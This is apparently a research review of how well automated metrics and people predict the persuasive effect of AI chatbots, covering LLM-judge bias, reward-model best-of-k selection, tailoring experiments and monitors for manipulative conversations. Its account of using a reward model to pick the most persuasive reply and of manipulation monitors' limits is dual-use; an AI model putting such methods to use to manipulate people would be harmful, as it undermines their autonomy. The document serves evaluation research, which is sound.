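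A study with few readers per message can still show whether a metric works at all. With 3,000 readers, researchers could test 60 messages on 50 people each or 1,000 messages on three people each. A perfect metric would have an expected correlation of 0.47 with 60 messages and 0.13 with 1,000. But the correlation is much more precise with 1,000 messages, so 0.13 would be about four standard errors from zero, while 0.47 would be only about three and a half. Researchers might wrongly conclude that the metric failed if they compared the 0.13 with 1 instead of with the highest correlation they could expect from so few readers per message.

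### A null result with three readers per argument

Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) reports a failure of this kind. Participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in favour of it, and rated the claim again. Anthropic chose 56 claims on topics where few people have fixed views, such as content moderation and space exploration. Five Claude models each wrote one argument per claim under each of four prompts, and people wrote three more per claim, for a total of 1,288. Three people read each argument, and most readers either didn't change their rating or raised it by one point.

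Anthropic also ran a similar procedure with language models in place of people. It found that the models' scores "did not correlate well" with the human results, but didn't give the correlation or say whether it had compared single arguments or averages for each model.

If Anthropic compared single arguments, we can learn little about the metric from the result. Under the assumptions above, a perfect metric would have reached a correlation of about 0.13, and a metric that correlated at 0.5 with the true effects would have reached about 0.06. Most people would call either correlation poor. The arguments came from weak and strong models and from ordinary people, and one of the prompts allowed made-up evidence, so the standard deviation of their true effects may well have been more than 1.5 points. But even if it was 4 points, a perfect metric would have reached only 0.33.

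If Anthropic compared each model's average, the small number of readers per argument matters much less. Each average came from 672 readings (224 arguments with three readers each), so its standard error would be about 0.8 points on a 0–100 scale. A poor correlation would then be more worrying, although five models are too few to estimate a correlation well.

The result was a good reason not to rely on those scores without further testing, but it doesn't show that language models can't recognise a persuasive argument. Anthropic suggested that models might favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding the task needs. We can't tell from the result which explanation is right. The models involved are also now several generations old.

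### Judges that reward agreement

There is stronger evidence that LLM judges also give higher persuasiveness scores to claims they agree with. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked models to rate single sentences that offered no evidence. One sentence said that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19, and another said that it cannot. Human raters gave both 1 out of 7 for persuasiveness, because neither contained an argument. A language model gave the false sentence 1 and the true one 6, and justified the 6 by referring to evidence that wasn't in the sentence.

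All 15 models that Zahraei and colleagues tested had this bias. For harmful claims, the average gap between a claim and its negation ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya Expanse 8B, and in some tests of misinformation it reached 3.4. Instructing the models to judge only the rhetoric, regardless of agreement with the claim, didn't remove the bias. In 88% of the failures the researchers examined, the model identified the sentence's lack of evidence but still gave it a high score.

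Training a judge model on invented claims can change how persuasive it rates messages about them. The researchers trained a model on 1,002 invented documents that praised a fictional person, Soriel Anvik. Afterward, the model's score for the bare sentence "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. These are individual cases, and the average shifts were smaller, at roughly 1 to 1.7 points. Because Anvik is fictional, the shifts must come from what the model learned in training, not from true claims being easier to believe.

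Most of the models were small or are now old, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, so the bias may be larger or smaller in current frontier models. The human ratings measured how persuasive people found the sentences, not whether the sentences changed anyone's mind.

When ten drafts argue for the same claim, this bias shifts all their scores in the same direction, so their ranking may stay the same unless the scores bunch together at one end of the scale. But the bias can decide the ranking when messages take opposite sides of an issue. Someone who used such a judge to search for the most dangerous misinformation might miss a skilful argument for a false claim, because the judge would score it low for being false.

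### Picking the winning argument in an online debate

Change My View, a Reddit forum, offers a test based on what people did after reading. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a delta symbol to a reply that changes their mind. A standard dataset pairs a reply that earned a delta with a similar reply from the same discussion that didn't. The metric has to identify the reply that earned the delta, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

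In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on 807 pairs of replies. They first showed a model both replies and asked which was more persuasive, but the models tended to choose the second one, so the researchers had them score each reply separately from 1 to 10. In the researchers' own method, a model rates a reply on six persuasion strategies, such as oversimplifying the problem or attacking an opponent's reputation, and the researchers either average the six scores or train a small neural network to combine them.

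*A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (Hoang, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) also tested methods on 807 pairs from this dataset. One method was a simple statistical model that used only how often each word appeared.

| Method | Accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | |
| Word frequencies | 56.5% | Hoang and colleagues |
| LLM scores each reply by itself | 53.8–56.7% | Labruna and colleagues |
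| LLM scores each reply after reading the original post | 59.0–62.0% | Labruna and colleagues |
| LLM chooses between the two replies | 56.9–64.9% | Hoang and colleagues |
| Average of six strategy scores | 60.6–62.8% | Labruna and colleagues |
| Strategy scores combined by a trained network | 61.3–64.5% | Labruna and colleagues |

With 807 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the methods at the bottom of the table are clearly better than guessing but hard to tell apart. A language model that saw only the reply did no better than counting words. Also showing the model the original post raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points, presumably because whether a reply persuades depends on the opinion it answers.

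Accuracy also varied by topic. With averaged strategy scores, Google's Gemma-3-12B picked the winner in 70% of pairs about food and culture but only 59% of pairs about economics and politics, which are closer to the subjects of most persuasion experiments. Newer models may do better overall, since the strongest model tested was OpenAI's o3.

Hoang and colleagues report much higher accuracy, between 73% and 83%, for a method that combines language models' ratings of features such as how interesting or shareable a reply is. But the language models rated both replies together, and the paper describes the pair they received as "one labeled positive, one negative". If the prompt included those labels, it revealed the right answer, and the ratings could simply have reflected that. It's also odd that Gemma 2 produced the ratings that gave the best result (82% to 83%), because it was the worst of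 the three models at choosing a winner directly (57%).

Deltas have an advantage over other measures of single messages. The same person usually had the chance to read both replies, so that person's open-mindedness can't explain why one reply won. But a delta reflects only one person's response, and a reply that persuades most readers may fail to persuade the person who started the discussion. A good reply may also earn no delta because an earlier one had already made the same point. So even a metric that perfectly measured every reply's average effect would sometimes score the losing reply higher.

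Labruna and colleagues also used their method to predict readers' ratings in Anthropic's data. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.82 points on the 7-point scale, compared with about 1.5 for language models that guessed the rating. On a set of conversations asking for charity donations, the typical error fell from more than $100 to $4.63. These improvements probably reflect calibration more than skill at comparing messages. A method trained on real outcomes learns that most readers barely change their ratings and that most donations are small, which is enough to avoid wild guesses. A fairer baseline would predict the same average change for every reader and the same donation for every conversation.

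### How well people predict

People aren't much better at this, even when it is their job. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, had campaign staff, pollsters, advocates and members of the public predict the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues. The professionals did no better than the public, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Neither group did much better than chance, according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*.

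Many organisations ask members of the target audience to rate how persuasive draft messages are, rather than relying on experts' intuition. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages that had both ratings of this kind and measured effects. The higher-rated message was also the more effective one in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly different from chance.

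Noise in the measured effects explains some of the misses, but probably not most. Under the assumptions above, the ratings would have picked the truly better message about 61% of the time if each message had 200 readers, and about 68% if each had 50.

This is a problem for any automated metric validated against people's ratings of persuasiveness. A metric that reproduced those ratings perfectly would have chosen the same message as the audience in every pair, so it would also have been right 58% of the time.

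*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports a similar result for COVID-19. People rated several messages as more persuasive than a standard public health message. Researchers then tested four messages on separate groups of people. All four increased intentions to follow the guidelines compared with no message, but none consistently did better than the standard message across three studies.

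*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis that defenders of audience ratings cite, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. That correlation is across people, not across messages. Someone who already favours a policy is likely both to find a message for it convincing and to report a favourable attitude afterward, which would produce a positive correlation even if the ratings contained no information about which message worked better.

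Forecasts aren't always so poor. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people predicted the effects of seven messages that encouraged Americans to wear masks. Their predictions correlated with the measured effects, so they gave some information about how the messages ranked. Academics and behavioural science practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects. The study also had far fewer messages than the political study, which had 172.

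An automated metric could still outperform people because it can learn from the measured effects of thousands of messages or conversations, while most campaigners never find out which of their messages worked.

### How a weak predictor can help a persuader

The best evidence that a metric can distinguish between messages from the same model comes from a reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built in 2025. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations, cutting each one off after every turn so that the model would learn to predict the final persuasive impact from an unfinished conversation. They also trained it to predict what the person would write next and how they would rate the conversation, which helped prevent it from memorising the training data.

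During new conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn, or 20 in a later experiment. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This is called best-of-k selection, where k is the number of candidates.

For two open-source Llama models, selection added 2.32 pp to a baseline effect of 7.3 pp. For models that companies had already trained for release, it added an average of 0.63 pp to a baseline of 9.8 pp. That average combines two experiments. One, with 12 candidates and about 4,200 participants in these conditions, found no gain (−0.08 pp). The other, with 20 candidates and about 18,400 participants, found a gain of 0.80 pp.

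The researchers randomly assigned people to conversations with or without selection, and all the candidate replies at a given turn came from the same model and prompt. The reward model must therefore have been able to distinguish more persuasive replies from less persuasive ones to some extent.

That ability may have been slight. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. A reply with a score that far above the mean doesn't have an effect equally far above the mean, unless the metric is perfect. On average its effect is higher by only 1.63 times the correlation between scores and effects. In percentage points, therefore,

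gain = correlation × standard deviation of the replies' effects × expected maximum of k draws

If the effects of the possible replies at each turn have a standard deviation of 1 pp, and the reward model's scores correlate with them at only 0.2, it would pick the better of two replies about 56% of the time, which is worse than most of the methods in the debate study. But using it to choose from 12 replies would still add 0.2 × 1 × 1.63, or 0.33 pp, per turn. Conversations averaged seven turns, so if the gains add up, the total is about 2.3 pp, almost exactly what the open-source models gained.

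These inputs are only illustrative. A correlation of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 pp would give the same total, and the experiment shows only their product. The total gain may also be less than the sum of the gains from each reply if later replies repeat what earlier ones achieved.

Under the formula, the smaller gain among released models has two possible explanations. Their replies may differ less from one another, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, leaving the reward model less to choose from. Or the reward model may have been less accurate for those replies. The number of candidates matters much less, because the expected maximum grows slowly, from 1.63 for 12 candidates to 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

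A direct measure of the reward model's accuracy would help to separate these explanations. The paper's supplement describes how the researchers trained the model without giving its accuracy on conversations outside the training data. That figure could also mislead, because about half of the training conversations included the person's initial attitude, and final attitudes depend heavily on initial ones. A model could therefore predict final attitudes well even if its scores didn't identify the better reply. A more useful test would randomly assign people at the same point in a conversation to different candidate replies, then compare the measured effects with the model's scores.

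Hackenburg and colleagues consider the gain a lower bound on what a reward model could achieve. If the reward model could also choose among replies written under different prompts, the candidates would vary more and the formula would predict a larger gain.

The researchers' other training method was to have models imitate the quarter of conversations in which people's attitudes had moved furthest beyond what their background and initial views predicted. This added only 0.26 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.230).

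Noise is a plausible reason. Each conversation had one participant, so a large change of attitude usually reflects something about that person rather than an unusually good conversation. If the assumptions behind the noise ceiling also hold for conversations, the selected quarter would be only about 0.14 points more persuasive than average. A reward model can do better with the same kind of data because it learns patterns across all the conversations and doesn't depend on each success being a good example.

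With the reward model's help, the persuasive effect of the small model Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A persuader who applies a weak metric to thousands of replies benefits from the average gain, even though many of the individual choices are wrong. The reward model's success therefore doesn't mean that someone could use it to identify the few persuasive conversations in a log.

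### Features that may be results of persuasion

Chen and colleagues also used GPT-5.2's ratings of ten conversation features to look for strategies associated with larger attitude changes. GPT-5.2 rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each feature, and a research assistant checked 100 of them. The researchers then estimated how much more people's attitudes changed, on a five-point scale, for each additional point on a strategy's rating.

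| Strategy | Change in attitude per rating point | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to action | 0.379 | 0.337 to 0.421 |
| Sources, evidence and numbers | 0.007 | −0.013 to 0.026 |
| Hedging and trade-offs | −0.117 | −0.152 to −0.082 |
| Challenging or rebutting the person | −0.334 | −0.365 to −0.303 |

The estimates hardly changed when the researchers compared only conversations with the same model and prompt, so the estimates describe differences between individual conversations.

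A metric based on these features might seem to work well only because it detects persuasion that has already happened. A chatbot is more likely to suggest signing a petition once someone has come to agree with it, and more likely to keep rebutting someone who still disagrees. Calls to action would then correlate with large changes in attitude, and rebuttals with small ones, even if neither had any influence. Chen and colleagues warn that a chatbot may adapt its strategy to how receptive the person is.

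The estimate for calls to action also seems too large to be purely a causal effect. A change of 0.379 on a five-point scale equals about 9.5 points on a 0–100 scale. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, entire conversations moved people who initially disagreed by an average of 15.2 points. Slightly stronger encouragement to call a state representative seems unlikely to have nearly two thirds of that effect.

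Some evidence suggests that calls to action do persuade. GPT-5 with the plain prompt, the most persuasive combination in the November experiment, also had an exceptionally high rating for calls to action. Participants were randomly assigned, so differences between them are unlikely to explain this. But GPT-5 may have persuaded people in some other way and then encouraged them to act.

The result for sources and numbers is also ambiguous. It could be an example of the split between levels, given the strong results for claim counts across conditions. But the information prompt had no overall advantage in these experiments either, so evidence may have mattered less in them. Chatbots may also cite more evidence when someone is sceptical and therefore harder to persuade, which could hide a real benefit.

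A sign that appears only after a person changes their mind can still help identify conversations in which someone was probably persuaded. It is much less useful for predicting which conversation will persuade, or for deciding what a chatbot should be prevented from doing. To find out whether a strategy causes persuasion, researchers would have to assign it at random. An easier but partial check would be to rate only the chatbot's opening message, which it writes before the person says anything in the conversation.

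## Can anyone predict which person a message will persuade?

Nobody can check a prediction that a message will persuade a particular person. The message's effect is the difference between the person's opinion after receiving it and the opinion they would have held at that moment without it, and researchers can observe only one of the two.

Testing the same person twice doesn't solve the problem. Doctors can sometimes give a patient a drug, wait for it to wear off, and then give a placebo. Persuasion wears off too slowly for this. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) contacted participants again after a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

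### Why a change of mind isn't an effect

The change in a person's ratings from before to after a message reflects both the message's effect and noise. Suppose a conversation raises everyone's opinion by exactly 9 points on a 0–100 scale, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The error in the change between two ratings then has a standard deviation of about 14 points. About a quarter of participants would seem to have moved away from the AI's position, and about 7% would seem to have moved toward it by more than 30 points, even though the conversation had the same effect on all of them.

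Another part of the change is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. If people's true opinions average 50 with a standard deviation of 25, someone who first gives a rating of 10 will give a second rating of about 15.5 on average, without any persuasion. This happens because some of the people who gave a 10 rated below their true opinion by chance and are unlikely to do so again. In several experiments, including the one Chen and colleagues ran in November 2025, the AI always argued against the participant's initial view, so regression to the mean moved ratings in the same direction as the AI's arguments. Comparison with a control group removes regression to the mean from the average effect but not from any one person's change.

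For these reasons, a metric can predict who will change their answer without predicting who will change it because of the message. Say 1,000 people who oppose a policy receive a message in favour of it, and another 1,000 don't. In each group, half are undecided and half hold firm views.

| Type of person | Switch without the message | Switch with the message | Switches the message adds, per 500 people |
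|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 30% | 32% | 10 |
| Firm | 2% | 12% | 50 |

Of the 220 people who switched after receiving the message, 160 were undecided, but most of those 160 would have switched without it. The message added 60 switches, and 50 of them came from people with firm views. A metric that gives undecided people high scores would still look accurate to anyone who studied only the people who received the message. A campaign that could afford to reach only half the population and relied on this metric would target the undecided half and miss most of the people the message would persuade.

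Even the last column shows only net changes. The message may have persuaded 2% of the undecided people and put nobody off, or it may have persuaded 32% and put off the 30% who would otherwise have switched. The experiment would produce the same percentages either way, just as Robinson's census totals fitted many different numbers of people who belonged to both groups.

### Effects on types of people

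Experiments can estimate a message's average effect on a type of person by comparing people of that type who received it with those who didn't. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved participants by 15.9 percentage points overall, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed with the AI's position. Part of this difference comes from the 100-point scale, since someone who starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points.

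The same approach can test a metric meant to predict who is persuadable. Researchers would score everyone before the experiment, assign people at random to a message or a control group, and check whether the effect is larger among people with high scores. If half of N participants receive the message and ratings have a standard deviation of σ after adjusting for first ratings, the standard error is 2σ/√N for the average effect and 4σ/√N for the difference in effect between the high-scoring and low-scoring halves of the sample. Estimating the difference as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many participants. If σ is 14 points, estimating the difference with a standard error of 1 point takes about 3,100 participants.

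Researchers could also estimate how persuadable one person is in general by testing them on many issues, with persuasion on a random half and unrelated conversation for the rest. But with the noise assumed above, the standard error would be about 6 points with ten issues in each half, and still nearly 3 with fifty. The estimate would also be an average across issues, which may differ from the effect of a particular message on that person.

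### How much does tailoring add?

Nobody can directly measure how much a message's effect varies between people. The spread of ratings sets limits on this variation, but they are too wide to help much. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points in the control group and 22 in the message group, the standard deviation of the individual effects could be anywhere from 2 to 42 points.

Experiments on personalisation provide indirect evidence. If different messages persuade different people, and a persuader can predict which message works on whom, tailored messages should be more persuasive than generic ones.

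In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added 0.43 pp (interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the average effect. The researchers tried three methods:

- They added the person's initial rating and written explanation of it to the model's prompt.
- They trained models on conversations, about half of which came with the person's rating, explanation and nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI.
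- They gave the same information to the reward model that chose among the AI's candidate replies.

None of these methods added more than 1 pp in any study. The reward model's result is the most relevant to automated metrics. The researchers randomised whether the model received the personal information, so the comparison shows how much a metric gained from information about the person being persuaded.

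These figures may understate the value of adapting to a person, because a chatbot without the extra information can still respond to what the person writes. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by also testing single messages. GPT-4 tried to change Americans' views on immigration in one experiment (1,862 participants) and on school education in another (1,819). Some people read a generic message and some read one tailored to their personal characteristics and beliefs. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or encouraged them to find their own reasons to change.

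The effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 points, and the tailored message was not clearly better than the generic one. The experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they would probably have missed a gain as small as Hackenburg and colleagues' 0.43 pp. So the two sets of results are consistent. Argyle and colleagues add that harder-to-obtain information about a person might make tailoring more effective.

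The best-known result in favour of personalisation is weaker than it first appeared. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had people debate a human or GPT-4, and gave some of these opponents personal information about the person they were debating. GPT-4 with this information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% (interval 26.0% to 160.7%) compared with a human opponent without it. GPT-4 without the information raised the odds by 21.9%, which could easily be chance. The information did not clearly help human debaters.

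Those figures compare GPT-4 with humans, so they don't directly show what the personal information added. The paper originally reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without that information (P = 0.04), but in September 2026 the researchers corrected a calculation error in an *Author Correction*. The corrected difference is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (P = 0.07). When the two versions weren't equally persuasive, the one with personal information would therefore do better about 60% of the time, with an interval from 49% to 69%. The experiment is compatible with either no benefit from personalisation or a large one.

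Other studies have found benefits from personalisation. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported that ChatGPT messages matched to a person's traits, such as personality and moral values, could influence attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones.

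### Similar people or poor tailoring?

A small gain from tailoring could mean that people respond to messages in much the same way, or that the tailoring was poor. For example, two messages might be equally persuasive on average, with half the population responding better to each. If the better message for each person moves them by 10.4 points and the worse one by 9.6, perfect tailoring adds only 0.4 points, because everyone responds almost equally to both. If the better message moves them by 12 points and the worse one by 8, tailoring that chooses correctly 60% of the time also adds 0.4 points, although perfect tailoring would add 2.

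An average gain of 0.4 points fits both explanations, but better data or a better model could increase it only if people really do respond differently.

The donation appeals tailored to the wrong person give some evidence that they do. But in the example above, the wrong message reduces the effect by as much as the right one increases it. In one of the donation studies, matched appeals did no better than generic ones, and mismatched appeals did worse. The researchers suggest that a message seems less relevant when it appears to address someone else. This could make mismatched messages harmful even if people respond similarly to all other messages.

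Tailoring experiments also can't detect differences in how persuadable people are overall. If every message moves one person by 15 points and another by 5, choosing between messages gains nothing, but a metric that identified the first person would be useful. Argyle and colleagues found some signs of this pattern. When they divided participants by initial opinion, the overall effect sometimes differed in size between groups, but the differences between the four approaches within each group were generally not significant.

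*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study of deceptive AI arguments in which the effects varied with people's knowledge of the topic, involvement in it and prior position. A metric might therefore predict persuasion better from what someone already thinks about an issue than from their age or personality. That would help identify persuadable groups, but it might not help anyone write a better message for them.

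### Do models rank the same for different people?

If different models persuade different people, ranking models by their average effect on everyone could give the wrong order for some groups. Chen and colleagues' November experiment provides evidence on this from human participants, because it included both opponents and supporters of each policy.

| Model | Effect on initial opponents, pp (standard error) | Effect on initial supporters, pp (standard error) |
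|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 (5.6) | 11.8 (4.5) |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 (2.3) | 11.9 (2.4) |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 (5.0) | 9.5 (4.1) |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 (2.8) | 7.9 (2.7) |

The models ranked in the same order in both groups, except that GPT-5 drew level with Claude among initial supporters. The rankings were also similar on both issues. There is no sign of a reversal, but with only four models and large standard errors, this is modest evidence that rankings hold across people.

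However, the models moved initial opponents by an average of 10.9 pp more than initial supporters, a larger gap than the 9.3 pp between the most and least persuasive models in either group. We can't tell how much of this difference comes from the people, because nobody can randomly assign initial opinions and the two groups heard opposite arguments. On both issues, supporting the policy was the more liberal position, so the models may argue better for liberal positions. Chen and colleagues also mention the choice of issues and the kind of people who join online panels as possible reasons.

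The result was very different with simulated people. In the Reduce Meat test, which used one stubborn and one easily persuaded persona, Dementaviciute and colleagues found a correlation of −0.30 between the two personas' rankings of the fifteen models. The combined score was still fairly reliable, so a test can produce a stable overall ranking that doesn't describe either persona well.

With fifteen models, the interval around −0.30 runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.25, so the two rankings may be unrelated rather than opposed, but they are unlikely to be closely similar. The scoring may explain some of the difference between them. The simulated person first states its intention after the model's opening message, and the score is the change from then until the end. If a strong opening message wins over the easily persuaded persona, the model has little left to gain and gets a low score. The same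 model would have more left to gain with the stubborn persona.

The same language model played both personas, so the result shows that a description in a prompt can change a ranking, but not whether stubborn and persuadable people would rank models differently.

Robinson and colleagues compared how different groups of human readers ranked 22 debaters. The readers judged only how persuasive the debaters seemed. The table shows how often each group ranked a pair of debaters in the opposite order to the overall ranking.

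| Group of readers | Judgments | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5,580 | 2.6% |
| Left-leaning | 4,773 | 3.0% |
| Men | 4,095 | 4.8% |
| Centre-leaning | 3,582 | 3.5% |
| Right-leaning | 1,341 | 10.8% |
| Aged 61–70 | 795 | 10.4% |
| Over 70 | 174 | 22.1% |

Disagreement with the overall ranking rises almost steadily as the groups get smaller, which is what sampling noise would produce even if all groups had the same taste. Readers over 70 made, on average, less than one judgment for each of the 231 pairs of debaters. The larger groups also supplied much of the data for the overall ranking (women made more than half of the 9,702 judgments), so their rankings were bound to resemble it.

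Right-leaning readers' ranking was also somewhat closer to the automated logical scoring of the debates, ordering 30% of pairs the opposite way, compared with 38% for readers overall. Robinson and colleagues suggest that these readers may give more weight to logic, but they treat this as a hypothesis because the group was small. Distinguishing differences in taste from noise would require groups of equal size and an overall ranking based on separate readers.

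### Modelling one person's beliefs turn by turn

Moore and colleagues built PersuasionTrace, a system that tracks a person's belief throughout a conversation. GPT-5 tries to persuade a participant, usually over four turns, and the participant rates the proposition again after each GPT-5 message. Several ratings make it easier to distinguish a lasting change from a momentary one. But they don't show what the person would have thought without the conversation, and answering the same question repeatedly may affect the answers.

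Software sorted 84 of these conversations into two groups by how beliefs had moved. In one group of 44, beliefs ended only about 4 points closer to the AI's position on average. In the other 40, they ended about 44 points closer, after shifting a lot early on and then moving partly back. The software formed the groups largely from the size of the changes, so it would have produced a low group and a high group from almost any set of changes. The split is therefore not good evidence that people divide into stubborn and persuadable types, and it gives no way to predict which group someone would be in.

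The system also includes the probability-tracking persuadee that ranked the dummy persuader last. For each of 27 propositions, the researchers drew up a small network of three or four related beliefs. For example, someone who thinks that short videos damage attention spans is more likely to agree that social media make people stupid. After each message from the persuader, the simulation takes three steps:

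1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. It estimates which belief each claim bears on, in which direction and how strongly, and how far the claim relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. A fixed formula raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs. The change is larger when the claim's style suits the simulated person, who may respond mainly to logic, emotion or authority.
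3. A language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

The researchers tested how well the simulated persuadees matched human data in two ways. First, an LLM judge rated how humanlike they seemed, which doesn't show whether they can predict what a particular person will do. The second test came closer to measuring that. It used data from 76 people who reported their related beliefs before and after conversations about a single proposition. The researchers gave each simulated persuadee similar starting beliefs and measured how far its results were from a real person's. The error combined differences in the final belief in the proposition, the final related beliefs and the changes in those related beliefs.

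On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.1429 for the persuadee that tracks probabilities, 0.1450 for a language model with a description of the belief network, and 0.1454 for an ordinary language model. The best and worst of the three differed by a quarter of a point on a 0–100 scale. For comparison, the researchers calculated an error of 0.1507 from other people who started with similar beliefs. They call the result a pilot signal because the differences are small and the data are limited.

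All three simulations did slightly better than the human comparison, but this doesn't show that they can predict individuals. If outcomes follow a bell curve, predicting a person's outcome from the group's average is off by 0.80 standard deviations on average, while predicting it from a random other member's outcome is off by 1.13. So if the human comparison matched one person with another, a simulation that predicted only the average outcome for people with similar starting beliefs would have had an error about 29% lower than the comparison's, whereas the best simulation's error was only 5% lower.

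A more demanding baseline would predict that average for everyone, or predict no change, since about half of the participants in the earlier conversations barely changed their beliefs. Beating both would show only that a simulation can predict people's later beliefs, which include changes that would have happened anyway. To test whether it can predict the effects of persuasion, researchers could use it to divide new participants into groups predicted to be easy or hard to persuade, then randomly assign people in each group to a persuasive or an unrelated conversation.

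## Which level does an early-warning indicator need, and what test would show that it works there?

An early-warning indicator is a measurement that people watch because it should change before serious harm occurs. Whether it must be accurate for models or for individual conversations depends on the decision it informs. A regulator tracking whether AI persuasion is growing needs a metric that compares models accurately. If a company is searching its chat logs for manipulation, the metric has to be accurate for individual conversations, because even a perfect ranking of models wouldn't show which conversations were manipulative.

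| Decision | Level | What the metric has to get right | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the trend across generations of models | Model | The order of models that differ widely | Rank correlation with measured effects, including those of a later generation |
| Deciding whether a new model crosses a threshold | Model | The size of the average effect | Error in percentage points on models left out of the calibration |
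| Noticing a jump among frontier models | Model | The order of models that are close together | Share of close pairs in the right order |
| Finding the most persuasive way to use a model | Condition | The best of many prompts or forms of training | Persuasion lost by trusting the metric's choice, in an experiment that randomises people to conditions |
| Flagging manipulative conversations | Message | Which conversations with one model are manipulative | Share of flagged conversations that are manipulative, and share of manipulative ones that the metric flags |
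| Protecting susceptible people | Person | Whom persuasion affects most | Difference in measured effect between people with high and low scores |

### Trends, thresholds and jumps

The trend across model generations is the easiest of these to track. Models released several years apart tend to differ widely, so a metric can have many small errors without changing their ranking much.

A ranking can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the threshold is an average effect of 10 percentage points, someone has to convert the metric's score into points, with some error. Suppose the prediction errors for models left out of the calibration have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. To miss no more than 5% of models that are exactly at the threshold, the alarm has to go off at a predicted effect of 10 − 1.64 × 1.5, or about 7.5 points. Some models well below the threshold will then set it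 off too. That is acceptable if an alarm leads to an experiment on people, but not if it leads to a cancelled release.

The margin is uncertain because, with fifteen left-out models, the estimate of that standard deviation has a standard error of about 19%. The count of fact-checkable claims would need a much wider margin, since the 2025 conversion rate overstated a difference measured in 2026 by more than three quarters.

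Frontier models are harder because they lie close together, and the automated methods that researchers have compared don't agree on their order at all. Even experiments on people need large samples to separate them. For a standard test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of d points, the number of people per model is

n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where σ is the standard deviation of people's ratings.

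| Gap between two models (pp) | People per model if σ is 20 | People per model if σ is 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25,100 | 12,300 |
| 1.25 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 700 | 340 |
| 5 | 250 | 120 |

The two most persuasive models in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues differed by 1.25 points. The lower value of σ is plausible when researchers adjust for people's first ratings.

For early warning, detecting a sudden jump in persuasiveness matters more than ranking two nearly equal models, and experiments with people can detect a jump cheaply. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour in their 2026 experiments with expert persuaders. At that rate, if each person takes 20 minutes, participant pay would be about £2,000 for the 500 people needed to detect a five-point gap and about £32,000 for the 8,000 needed to detect a gap of 1.25 points.

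These are small sums for a company about to release a frontier model, so cost alone is a weak reason to rely on an automated metric at that point. Automation is more useful when there are many things to test, such as every intermediate version of a model during training. It may also be the only option for kinds of persuasion that researchers can't ethically try on participants.

### Prompts, conversations and people

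Someone looking for the most persuasive way to use a model may have hundreds of prompts to choose from, and can use a metric to shortlist some for an experiment on people. The metric doesn't need to rank every prompt correctly, as long as one of the best makes the shortlist. The natural measure of failure is the difference in effect between the best prompt overall and the best one on the shortlist. Researchers should measure this separately for each model, because the facts-and-evidence prompt that Chen and colleagues tested was associated with larger effects for some models and smaller ones for others.

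Flagging manipulative conversations is difficult even with an accurate metric, because manipulation is presumably rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 900 manipulative ones and 9,990 others, so only about 8% of the flagged conversations would be manipulative.

A monitor that detects manipulative tactics, such as lies or false urgency, could be useful even if it can't predict which conversations change minds. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind separates efficacy (whether a model changes minds) from propensity (how often it tries manipulative tactics). The makers of a propensity monitor would have to check it against human judgments of tactics instead of changes in attitude. How closely propensity and efficacy are related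 is still uncertain. King reports that some tactics may be more likely to lead to harmful outcomes, but that this needs more research.

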